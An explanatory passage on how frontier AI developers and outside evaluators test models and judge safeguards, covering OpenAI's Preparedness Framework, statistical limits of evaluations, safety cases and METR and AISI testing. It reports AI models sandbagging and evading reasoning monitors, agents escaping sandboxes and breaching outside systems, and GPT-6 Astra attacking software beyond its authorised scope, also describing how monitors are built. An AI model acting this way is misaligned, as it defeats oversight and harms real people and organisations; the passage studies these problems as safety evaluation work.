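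A company also needs to decide when in training to test a model. If OpenAI's forecasts suggest a model could be dangerous before release, the company picks a version saved during development and applies the framework to it.

### Elicitation and the lower bound

A test result depends on how hard the testers tried. If they ask a model each question once and give it no tools and little time to reason, they learn what a casual user could get from it, but the people in the threat model would be more persistent.

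OpenAI wants its tests to show roughly the most that the attacker in the threat model could get out of the model, which depends on how people will access it. If customers will use the model through an app, testers can work with strong prompts and good software tools. If the company plans to publish the weights, testers should also fine-tune the model, since anyone who downloads it could do the same.

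Refusals need separate treatment because a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have answered. For the High biology tests, OpenAI counted each refusal as a correct answer, which gives a deliberately pessimistic figure. For the Critical tests, it also ran a "helpful-only" version of the model that does not refuse. The second method is more informative where a company can manage it, because counting refusals as correct gives a model that refuses most of a test a high score that reveals little about its skill.

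OpenAI treats even a careful test result as a lower bound on a model's capabilities, but *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that a company needs an upper bound to establish that a model is not too dangerous. It proposes adding a safety buffer, a conservative estimate of how much better elicitation would raise the score. It also argues that a company unwilling to delay a launch would do better to use a buffer than to rush all its testing into the last days before release.

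The 2025 framework had no such buffer. In its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, OpenAI wrote that it incorporates "appropriate safety margins" when it decides whether to accept a risk, for example by treating a model as over a threshold when the company cannot rule that out. That partly answers the objection, although OpenAI doesn't say how large a margin should be.

### Ruling a capability out and showing that it is present

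A test can be good evidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability without being good evidence that it has one. A model that can't troubleshoot a failed experiment probably can't guide a novice through making a pathogen, so a low score on troubleshooting helps to rule that capability out. A high score doesn't show that the model has the capability, because the novice would also have to obtain materials and carry out the work. The Frontier Governance Framework makes this distinction for some of OpenAI's tests.

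A score just below the threshold is harder to interpret. Suppose the company sets an indicative threshold of 50 per cent on a cyber test, and Heron solves 42 of 100 tasks. This result may not show that Heron is below the threshold, because the 100 tasks are only a sample of the similar tasks the testers could have written. Heron might have solved 37 or 49 of a different hundred.

The 95 per cent Wilson interval is a standard way to allow for this. It contains every true success rate p that is reasonably compatible with the observed score on n tasks, using this condition:

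|observed score − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

To check whether 50 per cent belongs in the interval, the company sets p = 0.50 and n = 100. The square root is then 0.05, so the score may differ from 50 per cent by up to 9.8 points. Heron's score differs by 8 points, so 50 per cent is in the interval. Doing the same for every value of p gives an interval from about 33 to 52 per cent, so the company cannot rule out that Heron has reached the threshold.

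Using more tasks would narrow the interval. If Heron solved 168 of 400, the score would still be 42 per cent, but the permitted difference would shrink to 4.9 points and the interval would run from about 37 to 47 per cent. The company could then rule out a true success rate of 50 per cent, at least if chance were the only source of error. With a score of 42 per cent, it would need slightly more than 150 tasks to rule that out.

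A safety margin can reverse the decision again. Suppose the testers think that a determined attacker with better tools could add ten points to Heron's score. The company should then treat the threshold as 40 per cent, which Heron's score of 42 per cent exceeds. To pass a 400-task evaluation, Heron could solve no more than 140 tasks.

| Result | 95% interval | Threshold of 50% | Threshold of 50% with a 10-point margin |
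|---|---|---|---|
| 42 of 100 | 33–52% | Cannot rule out | Cannot rule out |
| 168 of 400 | 37–47% | Ruled out | Cannot rule out |
| 140 of 400 | 30.5–39.8% | Ruled out | Ruled out |

In the last row, the interval ends just below 40 per cent, so the company can rule out the threshold even with the margin.

The same calculation casts doubt on Astra's only score below a High biology threshold. Its adjusted ProtocolQA score of 45.37 per cent is equivalent to 49 of 108 questions, and the interval runs from about 36 to 55 per cent, which just includes the threshold of 54. This did not affect the outcome, because the other three tests already indicated High, but a company relying on ProtocolQA alone would have had no good reason to clear the model.

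The interval accounts only for chance in the choice of tasks. Even ten thousand tasks would not make the result reliable if the testers had given the model poor tools or if the tasks had little to do with the danger.

### How OpenAI judged Astra

On 6 August 2026, after a few days of new internal tests and expert assessments, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, and it announced this the next day. Under the framework, a model has Critical capability if it can either find and exploit zero-days (previously unknown flaws) of all severity levels in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or devise and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal.

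OpenAI spent the next three and a half weeks gathering more evidence. The most persuasive evidence came from trials in which its security experts could supervise Astra but not give it ideas or steer its research. Astra received the source code of a widely used browser, ordinary research tools and up to 64 helper agents. After 29 hours it had a working attack, but the experts found that the browser build lacked some of the protections in the public version. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the public version, and it succeeded in another 12 hours. In a separate trial, it took control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account within 12 hours.

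On 1 September, OpenAI designated Astra as Critical. The evidence was strong, but it did not clearly meet the threshold's wording, because a browser and an operating system are not obviously "many" critical systems. Irregular, a security company that tested Astra for OpenAI, saw it find zero-days in browsers, phones and cloud databases but observed no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI could have used that result to argue for a High designation, but it chose the more cautious reading.

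OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after it first said that it could not rule out Critical. It initially limited advanced cyber work to a small group of testers and planned to give more defenders access later. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that the new safeguards might also interrupt legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to security.

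OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but it did not do so in time. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI still wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it "will evolve" the framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described the rewriting as under way. When OpenAI designated Astra two weeks later, its announcement linked to the April 2025 version.

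OpenAI had written only that it expected to make the update, and it did strengthen its controls before release. But under the 2025 framework, OpenAI must halt development of a Critical model until it has specified suitable safeguards, and the framework doesn't set out those safeguards in advance. OpenAI worked them out in a few weeks, when the model was already finished, which is the situation an if-then rule is supposed to prevent.

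### Tests that models have outgrown

A test is saturated when models score too high for it to distinguish between them. OpenAI retired Capture the Flag and CVE-Bench, two of the tests it had used to assess High cyber capability, because they were saturated. It is considering retiring two of its four High biology tests for the same reason.

Saturation does little harm at the threshold a test was built for, because once a model gets nearly everything right, the company can no longer rule out High and should treat the model as High. But the company then needs a harder test for the next threshold and may not have one ready.

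Evaluation scores can also mislead if a model has already seen the test material. ExploitBench contains 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and measures how far a model gets in turning each into an attack. Astra scored 100 per cent even at its lowest reasoning effort, but OpenAI suspected that it had seen some of the material in training. On one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different flaw from another year and used that instead.

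OpenAI responded by building a new version of the test from 20 flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a company blog post, reports that Astra scored 39.0 per cent on it. The drop suggests that the first result overstated Astra's skill, although the newer flaws may also have been harder. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two zero-days during the test. A test of 20 flaws gives only a rough measurement, and OpenAI will have to keep replacing the flaws.

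Faulty tests can also make a model look weaker than it is. OpenAI dropped a test of AI research skill after finding that some of its problems could not be solved under the test conditions. It also found that the public grader for SEC-bench Pro, a test of finding software flaws, could not reliably trace a flaw to its cause, which limited the score any model could get. Readers of a Capabilities Report should ask what score a perfect model would get.

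### Models that recognise a test

A model that can tell it is being tested may behave differently than it would in use. It might deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. The Preparedness Framework tells testers to find an elicitation method that overcomes sandbagging or assume a conservative upper bound on the model's ability.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could sandbag undetected when OpenAI pushed it to evade the monitors that read its reasoning. Astra was also less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in that reasoning. OpenAI replies that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to break safety restrictions overall.

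That is a fair point about what Astra tends to do, but it relies on other tests that the model might also recognise. On 9 September OpenAI revised the system card to say that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings, and that readers should consider the results alongside its findings on evaluation awareness.

If Astra was sandbagging, or underperforming deliberately, OpenAI could be wrong to conclude that it is below Critical in biology and below High in AI self-improvement, since both findings depend on the model having failed to do something. Sandbagging does not cast doubt on the Critical finding in cybersecurity, because a model cannot fake a working attack by underperforming.

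A model can also pick up clues from a test without intending to deceive. In one biology test, OpenAI gave models five candidate proteins and did not tell them that exactly one would bind to the target. Some interim versions worked this out from a label in the computer environment containing "single_true". The released Astra scored zero, while the weaker GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.6 per cent, which is another reason to distrust the test. OpenAI retired the test and published the flaw.

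### Thresholds that become judgement calls

Capability thresholds are worded too vaguely for any test to settle whether a model has crossed them. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes that the High threshold in biology does not specify whether a model must enable 0.01 per cent of novices or all of them. OpenAI relies on holistic judgement to decide, which allows experts to discount a bad test but also makes it hard for an outsider to show that a decision was wrong.

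One response to this uncertainty is to assume that a model has the dangerous capability. SC Media reported that OpenAI would treat all its future models as though they could reach High in cybersecurity. This avoids arguments about borderline scores, but the High threshold then no longer distinguishes between models, and the deployment decision depends almost entirely on whether the safeguards are good enough.

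A company can also assume the worst about a model more easily when the consequences for the company are minor. If it already has High safeguards, it loses little by classifying another model as High. Classifying a model as Critical could mean halting its development, so the company would be much more tempted to interpret the evidence in the model's favour. Anthropic acknowledged a similar incentive in its own policy when it dropped its commitment to pause.

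The thresholds for AI research may be the hardest to apply. A model reaches OpenAI's High level if it helps researchers as much as giving each of them a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. This comparison gets harder to make each year because fewer researchers work without AI. One sign of the Critical level is several months of progress at five times the 2024 pace, which a company could confirm only after those months had passed. Anthropic's commitment to delay when it has a clear lead also depends on whether a model could automate or dramatically speed up AI research.

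Instead of that comparison, OpenAI uses tests such as having the model debug OpenAI's own failed research experiments. Astra fixed 78 per cent of 41 real bugs, which OpenAI says is below its indicative threshold for High. With so few bugs, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 63 to 88 per cent. If the threshold is below 88 per cent, it would be hard to rule out from this test alone that Astra's true success rate reaches it.

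These decisions will always require judgement, but a company can make that judgement easier to check. Before testing begins, it could give its board or an outside evaluator a dated list of the tests, thresholds and safety margins, along with the result that would lead it to call the model Critical. If the SAG later departed from the list, it would have to explain why.

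## Judging whether the safeguards are sufficient

Once the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) treats Heron as High in biology, the company has accepted that the model could help a novice make a weapon. It still has to decide whether a novice could get that help from the version it plans to release.

### From a route to harm to a test

OpenAI gives its answer in the Safeguards Report, which lists a test for each safeguard and the result it must reach, called the efficacy threshold. Part of Heron's report might look like this (the thresholds are invented).

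| Route to harm | Safeguard | Test | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| A novice asks Heron for help with a pathogen | Refusals and filters | Experts try to get dangerous help | No success in 200 hours of expert work |
| A user gets past the refusals and keeps going | Monitoring, with human review | Testers pose as such users | Monitors flag 95%; staff act within an hour |
| A banned user comes back under another name | Identity checks | Testers try to open new accounts | At most 1 in 50 succeeds |
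| Someone steals the weights | Security controls | Outside audit and a simulated break-in | Nobody reaches the weights |

OpenAI lists tests of these kinds in Appendix C of its Preparedness Framework, but it gives no pass marks there.

The safeguards against misuse by users support different claims. With refusals, the company claims that users cannot get dangerous help. With monitoring, it accepts that some will, but claims that staff can stop them before the harm reaches an unacceptable scale. With identity checks, it claims that the people who have access will not misuse it. OpenAI wants at least one such claim to cover every plausible route to harm it knows of. A route that nobody has thought of will not be listed or tested, so a reviewer should probably look for missing routes before checking the test results.

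A misaligned model, one that acts against its developer's intentions, needs separate treatment because identity checks do nothing to stop it. OpenAI requires safeguards against misalignment before it uses a model with High cyber capability internally on a large scale. The company might argue that the model reliably follows instructions, that monitors would catch harmful actions, or that the model lacks the permissions to do damage. It could also argue that the model can't act alone, but that is a finding about capability and may not hold for the next model.

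### The three findings open to the SAG

The SAG reads the Safeguards Report alongside the capability results, the threat model and a review of the risk that other companies' models already pose.

If Heron's monitors flag 96 of 100 test users, every other safeguard passes, and the SAG is confident that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, it can recommend deployment. If testers tried to open only ten new accounts, the SAG can ask for more tests, because ten attempts are too few to check a limit of 1 in 50. If 6 of 50 testers got back in after a ban, the SAG can find the safeguards insufficient and propose better ones or a different form of release. For example, it could propose restricting Heron to laboratories that the company has checked in person, where a false name would be of little use.

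OpenAI wants these recommendations to be as targeted and non-disruptive as possible while still reducing the risk. This is sensible when one safeguard has an obvious fault, but when the doubt is about the safeguards as a whole, it could lead the SAG to recommend another filter when it should recommend waiting.

### What 300 failed attempts show

Suppose testers make 300 independent attempts to get past Heron's refusals, and all of them fail. If each attempt has a true chance p of succeeding, the chance of 300 failures in a row is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. To find the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95 per cent confidence, the company sets this equal to 0.05:

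p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

So the true success rate could be about 1 per cent. A good shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of attempts.

| Attempts in testing, all failed | Highest compatible success rate | Successes in a million attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The 1 per cent is an upper limit. The true rate may be far lower, but the failure of all 300 attempts is weak evidence that it is. If the true rate were 0.1 per cent, there would be about a 74 per cent chance of all 300 attempts failing, but users would get through about 1,000 times in a million attempts.

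The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent and resemble those the model will face after release. Real attackers learn from each failure and change their approach. They also share what works, so thousands of copies may follow the first success, and the success rate can rise suddenly without any change to the model.

The testers' own attempts may not be independent either. If the 300 attempts were 30 variations on each of ten ideas, and variations on the same idea tend to fail for the same reason, the company effectively has closer to ten attempts than 300. With ten, the upper limit is 26 per cent.

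For these reasons, a percentage is probably not the best measure of a safeguard that people are trying to defeat. OpenAI also lists how much effort testers spend per success and how quickly staff fix a known weakness. Anthropic aims to have an internal team that finds more ways past its safeguards than all the participants in its bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders to report flaws. Meeting this goal would at least show that its testers are about as good as a large group of motivated outsiders.

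A novice would also need many useful answers to build a weapon, not just one, and a second safeguard may catch what the first misses. If filters let through 1 per cent of attempts and monitors miss 5 per cent, only 500 attempts in a million get past both, provided the two fail independently. But wording that gets a request past the filters may also get it past the monitors. In the worst case, the monitors miss all 10,000 attempts that the filters let through.

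Safeguards against a misaligned model have the same problem. In its November 2026 account, OpenAI judges whether its layers of protection are sufficient in combination, and acknowledges that monitors work better when a model writes down what it intends to do. A model that hides its intentions would therefore weaken the monitoring just when its alignment had already failed.

### The system card as a justification

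Outsiders mostly see this reasoning in the system card, but OpenAI does not commit to publishing the efficacy thresholds or the estimate of residual risk there. A reader may therefore learn that OpenAI considered the remaining risk acceptable, but not how large it estimated that risk to be.

The system card for Astra shows the form of the argument. OpenAI treated the model as High in biology, so the company had to have the matching safeguards in place before release. The card's caveat about observing no failures also applies to tests of safeguards, as the example of 300 attempts shows.

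OpenAI has also reported figures from monitoring its own training runs and staff use. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, probes first look for suspicious patterns in a model's internal activity. Other models then examine its reasoning and tool use, and investigative agents can read the full transcript and decide whether a person needs to step in.

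To test this system, OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from the Hugging Face incident. The monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them. In the original incident, the agents breached Hugging Face more than 30 hours later, so staff would have had more than a day to respond.

Replaying the recorded incident is a useful test because it measures the whole path from an escape to an alert. But OpenAI had expanded the monitoring after the incident, so the test used a case the company already knew about, and agents in a recording can't react to being watched. A live case from September is better evidence. A model in training reached the internet through a configuration fault, the monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Even so, a company can only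 time the escapes it detects, so these figures cannot show how many the monitors miss.

### Anthropic's Risk Reports

A Safeguards Report covers one deployment, while the Risk Report that Anthropic introduced in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy covers all of the company's models that are publicly deployed at the time. It also covers internal models that pose significant extra risks, including any that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. If it determines between reports that an internal model falls within the scope, it has 30 days to publish a discussion of how that model changes the analysis.

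In each report, Anthropic describes its threat models, the evidence about what its AI models can do and tend to do, and its safeguards and how well they work. It then assesses the absolute risk that remains from each threat. It also assesses the overall risk and explains whether the benefits justify it.

Anthropic must also report where its practice departed from what its last report described, and whether its earlier decisions to use new models internally still look reasonable. OpenAI's list of contents for a Safeguards Report has no equivalent requirement, although the company promises to review safeguards when it finds reasonable evidence that they are not working as expected.

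This test differs from OpenAI's because Anthropic also weighs the benefits. Under the Preparedness Framework, the SAG asks whether the safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. Anthropic can report that a significant risk remains and still go ahead because it thinks the benefits are larger. It promises to acknowledge such a risk even when its own models add little to the risk from rivals' models. Williams and Freund worry that such a report would provoke much less reaction than a pause would have. They also point out that no other frontier company explains its decisions to proceed in such a structured way.

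Risk Reports took over a role from Anthropic's fixed AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each of which had a list of safeguards. In October 2024, Anthropic stopped relying on tests specified in advance because its most accurate tests changed too often. It instead required an affirmative case that a model was far enough from the threshold. In February 2026, it also stopped listing the safeguards for future levels, an approach it now considers too rigid. It still uses "ASL-3" for existing protections such as filters, controlled exemptions for trusted users, and bug bounties.

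Instead of the lists, Anthropic recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm has not become significantly more likely. For a model like Heron, the argument would have to cover individuals and small teams, and probably show that they could not reliably get around the safeguards for long. Anthropic expects to meet this standard but does not guarantee it, because attackers keep adapting.

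A list of required safeguards is easier to check than an argument that the safeguards are sufficient. Anyone with access can see whether a company has installed a filter, but experts may disagree about whether an argument is strong, and Anthropic concedes that developers may have very different ideas of a good assessment. But the old lists were less complete than they appeared. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic never clearly defined the ASL-4 standards that were supposed to come next.

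### What a safety case needs in order to persuade

The established form for such an argument is the safety case, which the British nuclear industry formally adopted in 1965. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) compares its use in older industries with the versions that AI researchers have written since 2024. Its main criticism is that AI researchers start too late, taking a finished model, finding nothing terrible in it, and arguing from this that it is safe to deploy. Engineers consider an aircraft safe because of decisions they made throughout its design, and they treat a test flight without a crash as only part of the evidence.

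On this view, the company would start Heron's safety case before training. It would record that the training data contains information relevant to weapons and that nobody can remove all of it. It would explain how training Heron to refuse harmful requests reduces the risk, why this is not enough, and which further safeguards address the rest. A named risk owner would decide whether to accept the risk that still remains or spend more on reducing it. The company would keep the case up to date until it withdrew the model.

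A safety case also needs an argument for why the evidence supports the claim. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published AI example that places evidence directly under a claim of no risk, with no argument connecting them. For Heron, "300 attempts failed" would be the evidence and "novices cannot get dangerous help" the claim. The missing argument would have to cover why the testers were at least as capable as real attackers, why their attempts were varied enough, and what happens when someone eventually succeeds.

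A safety case can become what engineers call "paper safety", a document that approves a decision someone has already made. Greenblatt, an AI alignment researcher, argues that safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should focus on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case does gather evidence, throughout development. That answers only part of the objection, because whoever writes a safety case still sets out to show that the system is safe.

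One proposed remedy is to give reviewers a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous, alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that authorities such as the UK Ministry of Defence have already considered risk cases and rejected them. That is a reason to be cautious about formal risk cases, but a company can still ask one good reviewer to write the best case against a release.

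Feakins and colleagues have not yet shown that their approach would work for a frontier model. Their worked example covers weapons capabilities and deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developer's aims. The evidence in the example comes from published research on various systems, and nobody has used the approach to decide on a real release.

### No agreed measure of acceptable risk

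Every method so far ends with someone judging that the remaining risk is acceptable, and the AI industry has no agreed measure of acceptable risk. When OpenAI announced its 2025 framework, it promised stronger requirements for what it means to "sufficiently minimize" a risk. The framework added requirements for documents and tests but no maximum level of risk. The Frontier Governance Framework takes account of the scale and probability of harm, but its rules for accepting a risk contain no limit on probability either.

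Older industries set numerical limits on risk. Ziosi and colleagues cite the American aviation rule that a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of at most 1 in a billion per flight hour. In British nuclear power, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and a risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. AI developers mostly use capability thresholds instead, which describe what a model can do but leave out much of what determines the risk, such as how many people would try to misuse it. This makes it hard to say how strong the safeguards need to be.

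Two companies could therefore reach opposite decisions from identical test results, and an outsider could not show that either had broken its own rules. Companies also tend to judge each risk separately. If OpenAI found Heron's biological and cyber risks each acceptable, it would have no published rule for deciding whether the total was acceptable. If each new model only has to be about as safe as the models already available, the total risk can also rise steadily without any single release looking unreasonable.

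The usual objection to numerical limits is that they would be falsely precise. Ziosi and colleagues acknowledge that a single score can make an estimate look more exact than it is, especially for rare disasters with little or no history. For Heron, the company would have to multiply the number of people who seriously try to make a weapon by the chance that they get past the safeguards and the chance that they then succeed. If the highest plausible value for each of these is ten times the lowest, the highest plausible answer is a thousand times the lowest. The British nuclear limits are only a hundredfold apart, so the range of the estimate could extend from broadly acceptable to unacceptable.

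Another principle in British safety regulation, that a risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable", depends less on a single number. It requires a company to keep reducing a risk until any further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. Feakins and colleagues suggest this for AI, partly because even a tiny chance of human extinction would otherwise seem to rule out every release. But applying the principle still requires a rough estimate of the benefit. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 per cent. Without some estimate of the harm the monitoring prevents, nobody can say whether 20 per cent, or even 40 per cent, is grossly disproportionate.

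The objection to false precision is a good argument against basing a release decision on one number, but a much weaker one against publishing estimates as ranges with their assumptions. Ziosi and colleagues describe early work of this kind, including nine models of cyber risk that break an attack into steps and estimate how much AI changes each one. They also note that European guidance calls for a safety margin to allow for weak testing and for safeguards that people may get around, and that companies often omit this margin.

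A company can set such a margin without knowing the probability of a catastrophe. After 300 failed attempts to bypass its safeguards, Heron's company could plan for a bypass rate of 1 per cent and check whether its monitoring staff could handle 10,000 successful bypasses in a million attempts. If they could handle only 500, the company would need to strengthen its filters, add reviewers or plan for fewer users before releasing the model.

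## Bringing in outside evaluators and governments before release

Nearly everyone who has judged Heron so far works for the company that wants to sell it. An outside evaluator has no product to launch, but it sees only what the company lets it see, and it usually can't stop a release. How useful its verdict is therefore depends on the terms of the test.

### The terms of an outside test

The evaluator and the company must first agree on which version of the model the evaluator gets. METR began as a team at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which tested GPT-4 before OpenAI released it in 2023. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* repeats ARC's warning that it could not reliably judge the launched model without testing the final version and doing its own fine-tuning. OpenAI says it has supported independent tests of early versions since GPT-4. Testing an early version leaves time to act on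 the results, but further training can make them outdated. Heron's company could give evaluators an early version for the long tests and ask them to repeat a few on the release candidate.

They also have to agree whether to test with the safeguards on. Testing without them measures what the model can do and tends to do, while testing with them measures what a customer could get from it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has done both for OpenAI. In 2026 it tested Astra without the filters that block cyberattacks. From May 2025 it attacked the biological safeguards of GPT-5 and OpenAI's Agent every week, using tools unavailable to the public, according to BrainAI Pro's *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). OpenAI advises evaluators to specify which claim their set-up was meant to test, because the tools and software around a model can change how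 well it performs.

Evaluators need more time as models take on longer tasks. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra's median successful run took 42.6 hours in a cyber test AISI published in December 2026. An evaluator who had the model for a long weekend could have finished one round of runs, with little time left to investigate a surprising result.

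Outside evaluators also need funding. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, so it doesn't depend on AI companies' fees. However, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to their models and free use of them, and a company could end that access. Government institutes have public money, but it is unclear how other evaluators will be funded. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that evaluators need a viable business model. The CNBC report appears in Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

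If the evaluator thinks a model is unsafe and the company disagrees, the company can normally release it anyway. The evaluator then has influence mainly through what it publishes, and it loses most of that influence if the company can decide what it may publish.

In a pilot in early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models, read the models' reasoning and see non-public evidence about whether AI agents could deliberately cause harm inside a company. According to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, METR wrote a private report for each company, which could then approve the non-public evidence that METR wanted to use. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR stands by its conclusions but says it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It wants clearer standards for what future assessors and the public get to see.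 A commenter on the report pointed to a footnote acknowledging that any company could have left the process silently. If one had, the public might never have known that an assessment had begun.

The table compares four evaluators. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the American counterpart of AISI, and OpenAI's agreements with both are voluntary, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI*.

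| | METR | Apollo Research | UK AISI | US CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models tested | GPT-5.6 Sol before release; internal models at four companies | GPT-6 Astra before release; saved versions from OpenAI's training | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra before release | o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release in 2024, jointly with AISI and under an earlier name |
| Time | Three weeks for one test of Anthropic's monitoring | Four months inside OpenAI | Weekly tests of GPT-5's biological safeguards | Up to 30 days for the US government under the June 2026 order |
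| Access | Close to an employee's at Anthropic; narrower at OpenAI | Training data, monitoring systems and some staff at OpenAI | Models without cyber filters; non-public tools | Depends on voluntary agreements |
| Who pays | Takes no payment for risk assessments | No payment terms in thezvi's account | UK government | US government |
| Publication | Its own reports; Anthropic can remove a few kinds of information | Two reports; OpenAI can ask to redact confidential information | Its own findings | Some joint findings with AISI |
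| If it disagrees | It can publish its objections | It can publish its objections, within OpenAI's terms | It can publish its objections | It can advise; other officials may have powers to restrict a model |

### AISI's tests of Astra

AISI tested GPT-6 Astra in a simulation before release to see whether it would attack software outside the permitted scope of a security task. Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people's systems rely on, in 29.2 per cent of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 per cent and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). When AISI reworded the task to limit it explicitly to certain local systems, Astra still occasionally attacked simulated targets on the internet. It often asked for permission first, and an automated reply told it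 to use its best judgement, which it sometimes took as approval.

OpenAI's own tests suggested the opposite, with its system card reporting that Astra was better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. According to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, OpenAI also said that Sol had gone beyond the authorised target 48 per cent of the time and Astra never had. Both sets of results can be right, because the tests put the models in different situations. But a reviewer who had only OpenAI's figures could easily have concluded that the problem had been fixed in the new model.

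Apollo Research also tested Astra before release. Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* reports that Apollo's results were mixed, although Apollo found that Astra falsified data much less often than Sol.

AISI's result has two important limits. Astra may have behaved differently because it detected signs of a simulation, and AISI had switched off the filters OpenAI designed to block such attacks. So the test is evidence about what Astra tends to do, but it doesn't show how often the released product would get as far as an attack. AISI thought the model might attempt the same thing outside a simulation, and that sandboxing and monitoring might be needed as well as the filters.

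AISI published its account on 28 September, 25 days after OpenAI began rolling out Astra. OpenAI already had the finding at launch, because its system card described the simulated attacks, although Socket notes that the launch announcement left them out. The people deciding on the release therefore had the outside evidence in time. Everyone else had to rely on OpenAI's description of it until AISI published, while customers were starting to use the model.

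A test that finishes before launch can control the release only if someone has to wait for the result and respond to it. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does not specify any outside finding that would delay a release. Heron's company could do better by telling evaluators, before testing starts, which results would send the model back to the Safety Advisory Group. It could also agree that the evaluator will publish a summary on launch day, which would place very little burden on the company if the evaluator has already finished.

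### A harder test and a shorter wait

The timing was similar for the next model, GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI published its results on 1 December 2026, two weeks after OpenAI began selling the model, according to TRT Haber's Turkish news report *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. OpenAI said that AISI had tested a pre-release version.

The Zero Energy test simulated the network of a company doing sensitive research. The network had strong defences and no deliberately planted weakness. Each model started with network access but no login details, and had to gain administrative control of the research systems. Mathur reports these results in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, and Help Net Security adds the median time and cost.

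| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

By the same calculation as for the 300 failed attempts on Heron, a perfect score in only 12 runs is compatible with a true success rate as low as 78 per cent, which would still be alarming.

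The test conditions favoured the models. AISI disabled the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and one of the usual Windows protections was off because it did not work well in the simulation. A configuration error also let the models start further inside the network than AISI intended. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. For someone deciding on a release, the result is good evidence that the models can carry out skilled attacks on their own, but much weaker evidence about what happens when defenders respond.

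AISI had planned to use the Zero Energy test for several months, but models beat it the first time AISI ran them on it. Outside evaluators, like developers, can run out of tests that are hard enough, so a company that relies on them needs to ask whether they have a harder one ready.

### When the outside test causes the harm

In August 2026, AISI disclosed 19 actions that Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took during testing, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). The actions were part of a series of cases in which models tried to compromise outside systems. AISI described sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber evaluation. Anthropic's own tests had gone wrong in a similar way in an outside supplier's environment that a configuration error had left connected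 to the internet.

A company that gives an evaluator a model with its safeguards off relies on the evaluator to contain it. In October, AISI published an account of its security changes and the work that remained, and it ran Zero Energy with the internet off. An evaluation agreement should probably require the same isolation and live monitoring that the developer uses for its own dangerous tests. Some small evaluators may not be able to afford this. The company could let them test inside its own facilities, though this would make them somewhat less independent.

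### External review of Risk Reports

Outsiders can also check the company's written argument. A reviewer of an Anthropic Risk Report reads the evidence and judges whether it supports the conclusion, usually without running many new tests. Since version 3.2 of the Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 29 April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request an external review and approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers.

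This approval matters because a company that picks its own reviewer can pick a lenient one, whereas the Trust's members have no financial stake in the result. But Anthropic still selects the reviewer, and its summary of the change does not mention any power to delay a release until the review is finished.

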